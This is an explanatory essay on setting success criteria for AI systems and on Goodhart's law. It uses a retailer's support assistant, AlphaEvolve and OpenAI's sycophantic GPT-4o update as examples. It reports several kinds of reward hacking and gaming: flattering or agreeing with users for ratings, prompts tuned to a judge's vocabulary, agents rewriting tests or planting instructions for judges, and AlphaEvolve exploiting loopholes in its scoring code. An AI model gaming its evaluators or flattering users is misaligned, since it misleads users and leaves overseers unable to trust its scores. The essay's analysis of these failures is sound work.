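# Setting success criteria before building the AI systems optimised against them

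## Evaluators, generators and the gap between a score and quality

Developers usually improve an AI system by scoring its output and changing the system until the score rises. Many recommend choosing the scoring method before building anything, much as some software teams write a program's tests before the program itself. How well this works depends on how closely the score tracks what people want from the system, and on whether it still does once developers optimise the system against it. Economists and social scientists ran into trouble with such scores decades before machine-learning researchers did.

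Suppose a retailer builds a support assistant on a language model to answer questions about orders. The assistant is the *generator*, meaning anything that produces outputs, such as a model, a prompted model, a search program, or an agent that takes a series of actions with software tools. After each chat, the customer gives between one and five stars. The customer is the *evaluator*, meaning whatever scores or accepts outputs. A suite of software tests or another model can also fill this role. The retailer writes down a *success criterion*, a stated condition that an output or system must meet to count as good. In this case, the criterion is an average of at least 4.5 stars. The retailer wants customers to leave with correct information and a solved problem. That is *true quality*, and it exists whether or not anyone can measure it. The star average is a *proxy*, a quantity that the retailer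 can measure and uses in place of true quality.

At first, ratings and quality will probably rise together, since a clearer assistant solves more problems and earns more stars. But customers also reward other things. An assistant may well collect five stars for agreeing that a parcel is late when the customer has misread the date, or for promising a refund the retailer does not owe. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace this pattern to the raters, who may prefer responses that affirm their own views. A system trained on their ratings then learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality. Long answers also score well, because they look thorough and raters find complex answers hard to check. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score without delivering what its designers meant the score to measure.

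People can also meet a target without doing good work. Gresham College's *The Perverse and the Reverse* describes a financial services helpline that gave its staff a target number of minutes per customer query and tied their bonuses to it. The staff soon learned to hit the number fairly accurately. It was the wrong target, even though it was specific, measurable and within their control, as management textbooks advise.

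### Raising the score

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares methods of optimising a generator for a score according to whether they change the model's weights, the choice among its outputs, or its prompt.

A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour, and training adjusts them. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned reward. It needs scores for far more outputs than people could read, so developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, on comparisons in which a person saw two responses and picked the better one. The reward model learns to predict those picks and can then score new outputs without a person reading them. Developers can also use a *model judge*, a language model asked to grade outputs, usually against written instructions. Those instructions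 are often a *rubric*, a list of criteria that sometimes specifies how much each one counts. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program may be able to score outputs by checking the final answer or running tests.

Selection does not change the model's weights. In *best-of-n*, the system generates n outputs and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. The retailer's assistant, for example, might draft sixteen replies to each customer and send only the top-scoring one. This method can still exploit a flawed evaluator, because a larger pool is more likely to contain the rare reply that the evaluator badly overrates.

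Developers can also rewrite the prompt, by hand or with an automated search that proposes edits and keeps those that raise the score. Anyone can read a prompt, unlike weights, though a one-line edit may change behaviour a great deal. Wahi reports a production case in which an edited prompt raised the rate at which a model judge approved the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit had the system use vocabulary the judge tended to approve. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change. This is one self-reported case, but it shows that reward hacking does not require training.

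More training steps, more samples and more rounds of prompt edits all add *optimisation pressure*, which means the process favours high-scoring outputs more strongly. Researchers often track how far this has moved a generator with *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Each output has one probability under the optimised model and another under the original model. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, and it is zero if nothing has changed. If the assistant used to open 10% of its replies with an apology and now opens half of them that way, the divergence on that one feature is about 0.51. For best-of-n, Wahi cites a proven upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for sixteen samples and 5.9 for a thousand. In RL, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward,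 so that moving far from the original model lowers the total.

Distance is only a rough guide to danger, though, because the direction of the shift also matters. Wahi gives a small counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all worthless. The proxy wrongly scores one of them 1 and scores the others 0. Reducing the overrated output's probability to 15% can take a divergence of 0.280, but it lowers the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. Increasing that probability to 40% takes a divergence of only 0.013, but it raises the average overestimate to 0.40.

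### Goodhart's law before AI

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply to guide policy, and each tended to pick whichever measure of it had kept the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and a property bust would explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. He told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control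 purposes". He meant the remark as a joke, and based it on limited observation without deeper analysis.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell independently noticed the same problem in social statistics, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reports that he did so before Goodhart. Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it monitors. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test. In machine-learning terms, they had spoiled the *held-out evaluation*, the test cases or evaluators kept out of the optimisation process.

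The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the spread of audit through British universities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, took up the theme and listed reward hacking among five practical research problems. The contractors in Texarkana knew the target and acted on it, but in AI a search over model outputs can make a measure unreliable without any person or system trying to do so.

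### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that the single name covers.

The *regressional* variant needs only noise. If a score equals true quality plus a random error, selecting outputs with high scores also favours outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores. If quality and error both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread, an output that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. With this kind of noise, the output with the highest score still has the highest expected quality, and anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct the estimate. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that long-tailed errors can make further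 optimisation harmful.

The *extremal* variant appears when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits, so measured speed stops predicting damage in the same way. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to foresee than the regressional one because behaviour can change sharply as the system scales up.

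In the *causal* variant, someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal, as a teacher does by altering grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) describes a version for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

The *adversarial* variant involves another agent with its own goals. The usual example is a story, possibly a legend, that people in India began breeding cobras after the British authorities offered a reward for dead ones. Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 results to capture this variant because they judged the models involved too weak for adversarial strategies, but they warned that later models might be capable of them. By 2026, Wang and colleagues' catalogue of reward hacking included agents that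 rewrite the software tests they have to pass and outputs that carry instructions aimed at a model judge.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the historical statements. The scheme is still useful for choosing a remedy, because correcting for noise won't stop a teacher from altering grades.

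### The proxy compression account

Wang and colleagues propose the proxy compression hypothesis to explain reward hacking across language models. It starts with the evaluator reducing the many qualities that make a reply good, including truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number or a pass/fail verdict. This loses information, so different behaviours receive the same score. For example, an evaluator that checks only the final answer may not distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated one. The score reflects traits that are easy to detect, such as length or a deferential manner, better than traits that are hard to detect, such as whether the model used the reasoning it stated.

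Optimisation then amplifies the errors. An assistant may rarely give flattering replies before training, but if they score as well as helpful ones and are easier to produce, each round of training makes them more common. If this goes far enough, it becomes *overoptimisation*, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls.

After noticing the flattery, the retailer may retrain the reward model to penalise it, then retrain the assistant. The evaluator and the generator are then adapting to each other, and the assistant's next shortcut will be one that the revised evaluator misses. Wang and colleagues argue that such rounds often settle on blind spots that the evaluator and generator share, instead of removing them. Wahi distinguishes this process from the simpler one in which only the generator changes, because a defence that works in one may fail in the other.

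Wang and colleagues also expect the shortcuts to become more serious as models grow more capable. The mildest shortcuts exploit surface features such as length. In more serious cases, the model fabricates reasoning or manipulates the judge. In the most serious, an agent tampers with the tests or logs that people use to observe it.

The hypothesis mostly organises other people's findings, and the survey's claim that reward hacking is inevitable is too strong. Wahi points out that compression alone does not prove that hacking must occur, because a single number can preserve the correct ranking of outputs. If a proxy adds the same constant to every true score, every score is wrong, but the best output still ranks first and no harm is done. An error causes harm only if it changes the ranking and the optimiser can reach the outputs it affects.

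### Locating the fault

Suppose the retailer finds that its highly rated assistant keeps promising refunds that customers are not due. The retailer may have written the wrong criterion. The star ratings measure customer satisfaction quite accurately, but nobody included a requirement that promises follow the refund policy. Collecting more ratings, or more honest ones, would not help, because the retailer has to add the missing requirement to the criterion.

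Alternatively, the criterion was right but the evaluator measured it badly. The rubric required each reply to state the policy correctly, but the model judge passed any reply that sounded confident. Wahi mentions an incident of this kind, in which a prompt-optimisation process removed correct compliance rules because the labels (the supposedly correct answers used for scoring) were corrupted. Wahi counts both omitted requirements and wrongly assessed ones as proxy error.

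The criterion and the measurement may also both have been sound, but the model learned a different aim that happened to fit the training data. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Perhaps every customer in the training data who deserved a refund also quoted an order number, and the assistant learned to refund anyone who quotes one. The evaluator scored every training case correctly. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms closely related to reward hacking, but a more accurate evaluator would not fix it, because it would give the same scores on the same cases. The retailer needs new cases that have an order number or a valid claim, but not both. A single transcript of an undeserved refund will rarely be enough to identify which of these faults produced it.

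People who accept this still disagree about when to write the criteria and how much to expect of them. Some think criteria should come first, because a team that has not defined success will optimise whatever is easiest to score. Others think people discover their criteria by looking at outputs, so a list written beforehand will omit much of what they turn out to care about. A third group thinks no fixed measure withstands strong optimisation, no matter when or how carefully it was written.

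## The case for fixing the criteria first

Manning's *Evaluations and alignments for AI*, a textbook chapter for engineers, advises defining metrics first and then building systems to optimise them. It also describes a repeating cycle in which a team defines good performance, measures the system, studies its errors, adjusts it and starts again. So a team may rewrite its criteria after seeing how one version fails, as long as it settles them again before building the next. This position is much easier to defend than the claim that anyone can write a complete list of criteria at the start.

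### Four reasons for the order

If a team writes its criteria before building a system, it can't choose them to fit the system's output. Suppose the retailer instead builds its support assistant first, and it turns out to be quick and polite but often wrong about refunds. The team can then report only speed and politeness. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, because with enough measures, one will probably look good by luck. If each of ten unrelated measures has a 5% chance of showing an improvement that isn't real, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

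Writing criteria also exposes disagreements about the aim while they are still easy to settle. The retailer's finance manager may regard a goodwill credit for a late parcel as an error, while the support manager regards it as good service. Both would agree to "handle complaints well", and they may discover the conflict only when they have to mark the same reply as a pass or a fail. Google's *Evaluation-driven development*, a guide for web developers, similarly argues that defining criteria and reviewing outputs makes developers face what they have left unclear, much as writing tests clarifies what a software feature should do.

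An optimiser also needs criteria specific enough to compare outputs. A training run or an automated prompt search may have to rank thousands of candidate replies, and "handle complaints well" is too vague to rank them by. A criterion such as "promises a refund only where the policy allows one" at least sorts them into two groups.

Finally, a fixed criterion lets a team compare versions. If the March assistant passed 84% of a set of test cases and the April assistant passed 90% of the same cases under the same evaluator, either the assistant improved or the gap is due to chance, and the team can estimate how likely chance alone is to produce a gap that large. If the team rewrote the rubric in between, the two percentages measure different things.

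All of this assumes the criterion is a reasonable proxy, and Manning's chapter also warns about flawed metrics. Fixing a bad criterion early gives the optimiser more time to exploit it.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have tried fixing the criterion in advance on a large scale. In a clinical trial, they record many things about each patient and use one of them, the *primary outcome*, to judge whether the treatment worked. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare that outcome in advance.

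*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, while all 25 published from 2000 onwards had. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the later ones.

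Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. Earlier researchers could have chosen their outcomes this way, but these figures don't show that they did. Although 23 of the 30 earlier papers named a primary outcome, the researchers could have chosen it after seeing the results.

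Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. The registered and unregistered trials do not overlap in time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. They ruled out one explanation, that later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, because the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. The sample is also small, at 55 trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 (27.5%) had a significant primary result favouring the treatment, so 8% may be low even for large trials.

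The comparison with AI is also limited because a drug's chemistry does not change in response to the outcome researchers register, whereas developers write a criterion and then optimise a generator against it. Declaring the criterion in advance stops people from picking a flattering measure later, but it does not prevent reward hacking.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, develops the argument about usable signals. He starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and a moment to verify. His *verifier's law* holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By verifiable, he means that a task has five properties:

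- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- An evaluator can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- The score ranks solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Most benchmarks score each example only as pass or fail, but Wei points out that averaging the results over many examples produces a graded score. He explains verifier's law by the fact that neural networks learn through many small updates. Faster evaluation allows more updates, and more accurate evaluation puts more information into each one.

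People can also make a task easier to verify by working on it in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition mathematics problem. Test cases with good coverage do the same for many programming problems, as on Leetcode, a website of programming exercises. Suppose a policy expert at the retailer needs ten minutes to judge one reply, and the team wants to score 16 drafts for each of 1,000 customer questions. Judging every draft would take about 2,700 hours. If the expert instead spends ten minutes per question writing down the correct facts and the permitted refund, the work takes about 170 hours. A program can then check the facts and the refund in every draft, in that round and in later ones.

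The "law" is a rule of thumb, since Wei does not measure how verifiable tasks are or test whether the relationship is proportional. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so few of the benchmarks he draws on could have counted against the law. A check that meets the accuracy requirement on ordinary outputs may also fail on those that a strong optimiser finds, which is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Wei names tasks where checking takes longer than producing, such as fact-checking an essay or establishing whether a new diet works, so the ease of judging has to be argued task by task.

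### From a vague aim to a tested system

Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, asks for criteria that are specific, measurable, achievable and relevant. It restates the aim "the model should classify sentiments well" as an F1 score of at least 0.85 on a held-out set of 10,000 varied Twitter posts, a 5% improvement on the current baseline. (An F1 score combines the share of items the model puts in a category that belong there with the share of items belonging there that it finds.) A fuller version adds that 99.5% of outputs should be non-toxic, 90% of errors should cause only inconvenience, and 95% of responses should arrive within 200 milliseconds.

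The financial helpline's target of minutes per query failed only on relevance, which a team can't establish by making a number more precise.

Google calls its procedure *evaluation-driven development*, after test-driven development, the practice of writing tests before code. Developers first describe the problem as a contract that specifies the input type, the output format and any constraints. They write a simple first prompt as a baseline, build an evaluation, and then make small changes and measure the effect of each one. The evaluation takes more effort than ordinary software tests because a good answer can take many forms.

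Google's *Design your evaluations* applies this to an app that writes a motto and picks a colour palette for a company. The developers first list possible faults, such as a motto longer than six words, text with too little contrast against its background, or neon colours for a cosy café. They then turn these faults into criteria. Ordinary code counts the words and calculates the contrast, while a model judge with a rubric decides whether the colours suit the brand. Google tells developers to review real outputs, if they have any, when listing faults, and expects them to add metrics as new faults appear. This gives some support to the view that people discover criteria from outputs.

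The retailer's team could follow the same steps, here with invented figures. It starts with the vague aim of answering questions about orders well. The team decides that a reply passes if its facts match the order record, any refund it promises follows the policy, and it either resolves the question or hands the customer to a person. At least 90% of replies must pass. Because wrongly promised refunds cost money, the team adds a separate limit of one such promise per 1,000 replies. The finance and support managers mark twenty sample replies together and settle their argument about goodwill credits.

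Next, the team collects 400 past questions, including awkward ones from customers who misread a delivery date, left out the order number or asked for a refund after the deadline. Staff write down the correct facts and the permitted refund for each. The team develops the assistant on 200 cases and keeps the rest for testing. A program checks refund amounts. Once the team has compared a model judge's verdicts with those of staff, the judge assesses whether each reply resolves the question.

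The first, simple prompt passes 168 of the 200 development cases, or 84%. The team reads the failures, notices that the assistant often guesses which order a customer means, and edits the prompt so that the assistant asks for the order number. The new version passes 180 cases, or 90%.

A 90% pass rate on 200 cases does not establish that the assistant meets the threshold, because the cases are a sample of the questions that customers ask. The standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* independent cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 86% and 94%. To be reasonably confident that the true rate exceeds 90%, the team would need a pass rate of about 94% on a sample of this size. Halving the standard error would take four times as many cases.

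Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. If the team had tested each version on a different sample of 200, the standard error of the six-point gain would be about 3.4 points, and the gain could easily be luck. Suppose instead that the team tested both versions on the same 200 cases, and that the edit fixed 16 failures and broke 4 replies that used to pass. The standard error is then about 2.2 points, and the gain is unlikely to be luck.

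The refund limit needs a far larger test. With no failures in *n* cases, the upper end of a 95% confidence range is roughly 3/*n*, so if the assistant makes no wrongful promise in 200 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, fifteen times the limit. The team would need around 3,000 cases without a failure to bring that upper end down to the limit. Anthropic's example of a 0.1% limit on toxic outputs uses 10,000 trials.

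Finally, the team runs the assistant on the held-out cases, because the team chose its edits by studying failures in the other set. Google warns against patches that fit only the observed failure, such as banning one overused phrase in a title generator when the real problem is a lack of variety. If the team later finds that replies meet every requirement but put too many apologies before the answer, it can add a requirement. It should then rescore both versions under the new rule so that their scores remain comparable.

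Anthropic recommends many automatically graded cases over fewer cases with careful human grading, while Google recommends quality over quantity. More cases reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a consistent error, such as a judge that always passes confident, wrong replies. With 10,000 cases, the team would get a precise measurement of an inflated pass rate. Google's advice seems safer when the score feeds an optimiser, because a search can exploit a consistent error in a way that it can't exploit random noise.

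### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is probably the best success for fixing the criteria first, because its search cannot begin until a user has supplied the evaluator. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, the user provides instructions, a first program and code that scores programs. The system puts programs from its database into prompts, and language models propose changes to them. It then compiles and scores the new programs, and adds only the top-ranked correct ones to the database. It also keeps some variety among them, for example by evolving groups of programs separately, so that one early success does not crowd out other ideas.

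One of AlphaEvolve's first successes was in matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 grids by the school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for grids of complex numbers. Across 54 sizes of matrix, it matched the best known result in 38 cases and improved on it in 14. Saving one multiplication matters because programmers can apply the method repeatedly to blocks of a larger grid, so the work for an *N*×*N* grid grows as about *N*^2.792 instead of *N*^2.807. The task suits Wei's law very well because researchers can check by algebra whether a method gives the right product, then rank the correct methods by how many multiplications they use.

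Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several branches of mathematics. The system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. In the mode they used most, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a mathematical object. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and the evaluator scored what it found. One slow call to a language model could therefore set off millions of checks that each took little computation.

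AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions so that all of them touch a central one. The previous record was 592. It also found a smaller hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, a problem Wei gives as an example of a task with all five properties. For packing problems like this one, Georgiev and colleagues scored the size of the outer shape plus a penalty for overlaps, so the search could move gradually from an arrangement with overlaps to one without.

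The form of the score greatly affected how well the search worked. One problem was whether seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues scored each arrangement by adding up how far each pair was from touching, because counting the touching pairs would not have distinguished a near miss from a wide one. With this score, AlphaEvolve reached an almost exact arrangement in two hours. Earlier researchers had needed months of computing time, though they had also proved that an exact solution exists.

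*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, which suggests that the method does not depend on one company's models. How well it works does depend on the problem and the user. Georgiev and colleagues report that subject experts always got much better results than other users. On one problem, where the best possible sequence has 1,160 terms, AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms unaided and 380 with a hint. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. That is much longer than a few hours, perhaps because Georgiev and colleagues took their problems from the literature, where most already amounted to bounding some quantity.

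Wei also notes that overfitting to the test is harmless in these problems, because a scientist who wants one better packing does not care whether the program that found it works on anything else. Overfitting matters for the retailer's assistant, which has to answer questions that nobody has asked yet.

### Exploits in the scoring code

Even with criteria this exact, AlphaEvolve sometimes scored well without solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and trace it to loopholes in the set-up, such as scoring code that checks a condition only at sample points when the condition must hold everywhere.

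Georgiev and colleagues' clearest case concerns the fewest triangles (three points, all linked to one another) that a large network can have when it contains a given share of all possible links. Plotting this minimum for every share of links gives a curve, which mathematicians already knew. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for 100 networks, each of which gave one point on or above the curve. Their code joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, and a straight line between two points on a bulge passes below it, through combinations that no network can achieve. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which made its area smaller than the area under the true curve.

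The authors repaired the score with two facts about the curve: it never falls as links are added, and its slope never exceeds 3. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area under all of these lines. The true curve can never rise above that boundary, so no choice of points can produce an area smaller than the real one. With the new score, the search converged on the correct answer because the repair ruled out every exploit of this kind, including ones that AlphaEvolve had not found.

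In another problem, the first they attempted, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the necessary integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always found a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate to earn an impossibly high score. They did not rerun the problem, but they say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which a program can integrate exactly and which had worked on similar problems.

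In other problems, the researchers blocked exploits in advance. Rounding errors can make nearly parallel cylinders appear to touch at a great distance, so the code required every contact to fall inside a box of fixed size. In a search for a polygon with many equal distances between its corners, the score penalised very short sides so that bunching the corners together gained nothing. For a problem about functions and their frequencies, the researchers compared a fast check using rounded arithmetic with a slower one using exact fractions. The fast check allows a longer search but leaves more errors to exploit.

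The fault in the triangle problem was caught because AlphaEvolve beat a score known to be the best possible. The retailer has no such limit to check against. If its assistant's pass rate climbs from 90% to 97%, the team cannot tell from the number alone whether the replies improved or the judge became easier to fool.

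## The case that criteria are discovered from outputs

A team that doubts its pass rate can read the replies behind it. Some researchers and practitioners think people cannot write good criteria until they have seen what a system produces, so they would have the team start by reading replies. The retailer's managers might not think to forbid four apologies in one reply, or a lecture on refund policy for a customer who only wants a tracking number, until they had read a few such replies.

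### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw developers discover criteria from outputs while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build evaluators. A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests pass/fail criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, the model writes several candidate checks, either as code or as instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks.

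The researchers first compared EvalGen with a fully automatic system on 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the automatic system's nine checks caught 49%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of 84 medical conversations, the two systems did equally well, though each caught only a third of the bad outputs. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria for this test themselves, and two of them had graded every output, so they knew what tended to go wrong.

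Nine practitioners then used the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The sample task was to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets without extracting hashtags. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, though they had to start a new round to do so. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. A sixth participant wondered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

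Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are. The researchers conclude that people cannot settle their criteria completely before judging some outputs. They also doubt that a longer session would have ended the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to one model's behaviour, and a new model or prompt could change those criteria again.

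Nine short sessions can't establish that much. Most participants used a prompt someone else had written, for a task they had no stake in, so some of the drift may have come from learning what the task was. The two kinds of drift also deserve different responses. Adding a criterion for an unforeseen fault makes an evaluation more complete, but relaxing "every" to "most" because the model often fails the stricter rule may just lower the standard to match the existing outputs, much as a medical researcher might switch to an outcome that showed a favourable result.

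In a later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for three tasks, first from the prompt alone and again after seeing an output. They had five language models do the same. The criteria changed between the two stages and became more alike, because everyone wrote criteria about features visible in the output. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written this way may overfit to flawed responses, especially if models write them. The people in the study reacted to errors and gaps in the output, but the models did not.

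The experts often wrote their factual criteria as soon as they read the prompt. A dietitian doesn't need to see a bad meal plan to know that a plan must suit the patient's illness. How much a team has to discover from outputs therefore depends partly on who writes the first list of criteria.

### Studying errors before writing evaluators

In *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (2025), Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar (first author on the EvalGen study) answer "Generally no". They argue that ordinary software fails in predictable ways, while a language model can fail in endless ways that nobody will anticipate. A team that writes evaluators first gets stuck deciding what to evaluate, then spends effort on metrics that make no difference to quality. They recommend starting with *error analysis*, studying the system's actual mistakes, and writing evaluators only for mistakes that matter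 enough to justify the effort.

Suppose the retailer's team reads 100 transcripts and finds 18 in which the assistant guessed the wrong order, seven in which it muddled delivery dates and none in which it was rude. The team would write evaluators for orders and dates but not for rudeness. Reading transcripts works well for finding common faults like these, but it can easily miss rare, expensive ones. If the assistant wrongly promises a refund once in 1,000 replies, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing a case.

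Husain and Shankar allow an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as "never mention competitors". The refund rule and many legal and safety requirements would qualify. For a business with many such rules, the exception could cover much of the evaluation.

In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, Andrew Ng writes that many teams introduce automated evaluations later than they should because they think they must first prepare 100 or 1,000 examples. He suggests starting with about five examples and a crude metric. If a support agent has to issue a refund and write a suitable message, the first version might check only whether it issued the refund. The team then runs two loops, possibly in parallel, one to improve the system and one to bring the evaluation closer to human judgement.

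Ng also gives a test for whether the evaluation is at fault. If a skilled judge finds system A significantly better than system B, A should score significantly higher, and if the judge finds them similar, their scores should be similar. When the scores disagree with the judge, the team should adjust the evaluation.

Five examples can only reveal large differences. An assistant that passes all five could still have a failure rate of about 45%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. Running both loops at once also makes progress harder to measure, since a higher score may come from a better system or an easier test. Ng's test uses the judge as the standard, so if the judge is swayed by confident or flattering replies, the second loop will train the evaluation to score them highly too.

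### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version was markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed review.

OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight on each signal shapes the result. This time the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem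 because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared datasets, for skills such as mathematics and coding as well as for personality. The results generally looked good. A small number of users then tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and they seemed to like it. Experienced staff also chatted with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests used to approve a launch measured it.

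OpenAI went ahead on the basis of good numbers despite a few people's unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

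OpenAI then said it would start treating problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had already said it would revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

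The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A reply that earned a thumbs-up through flattery could score well in both training and the test.

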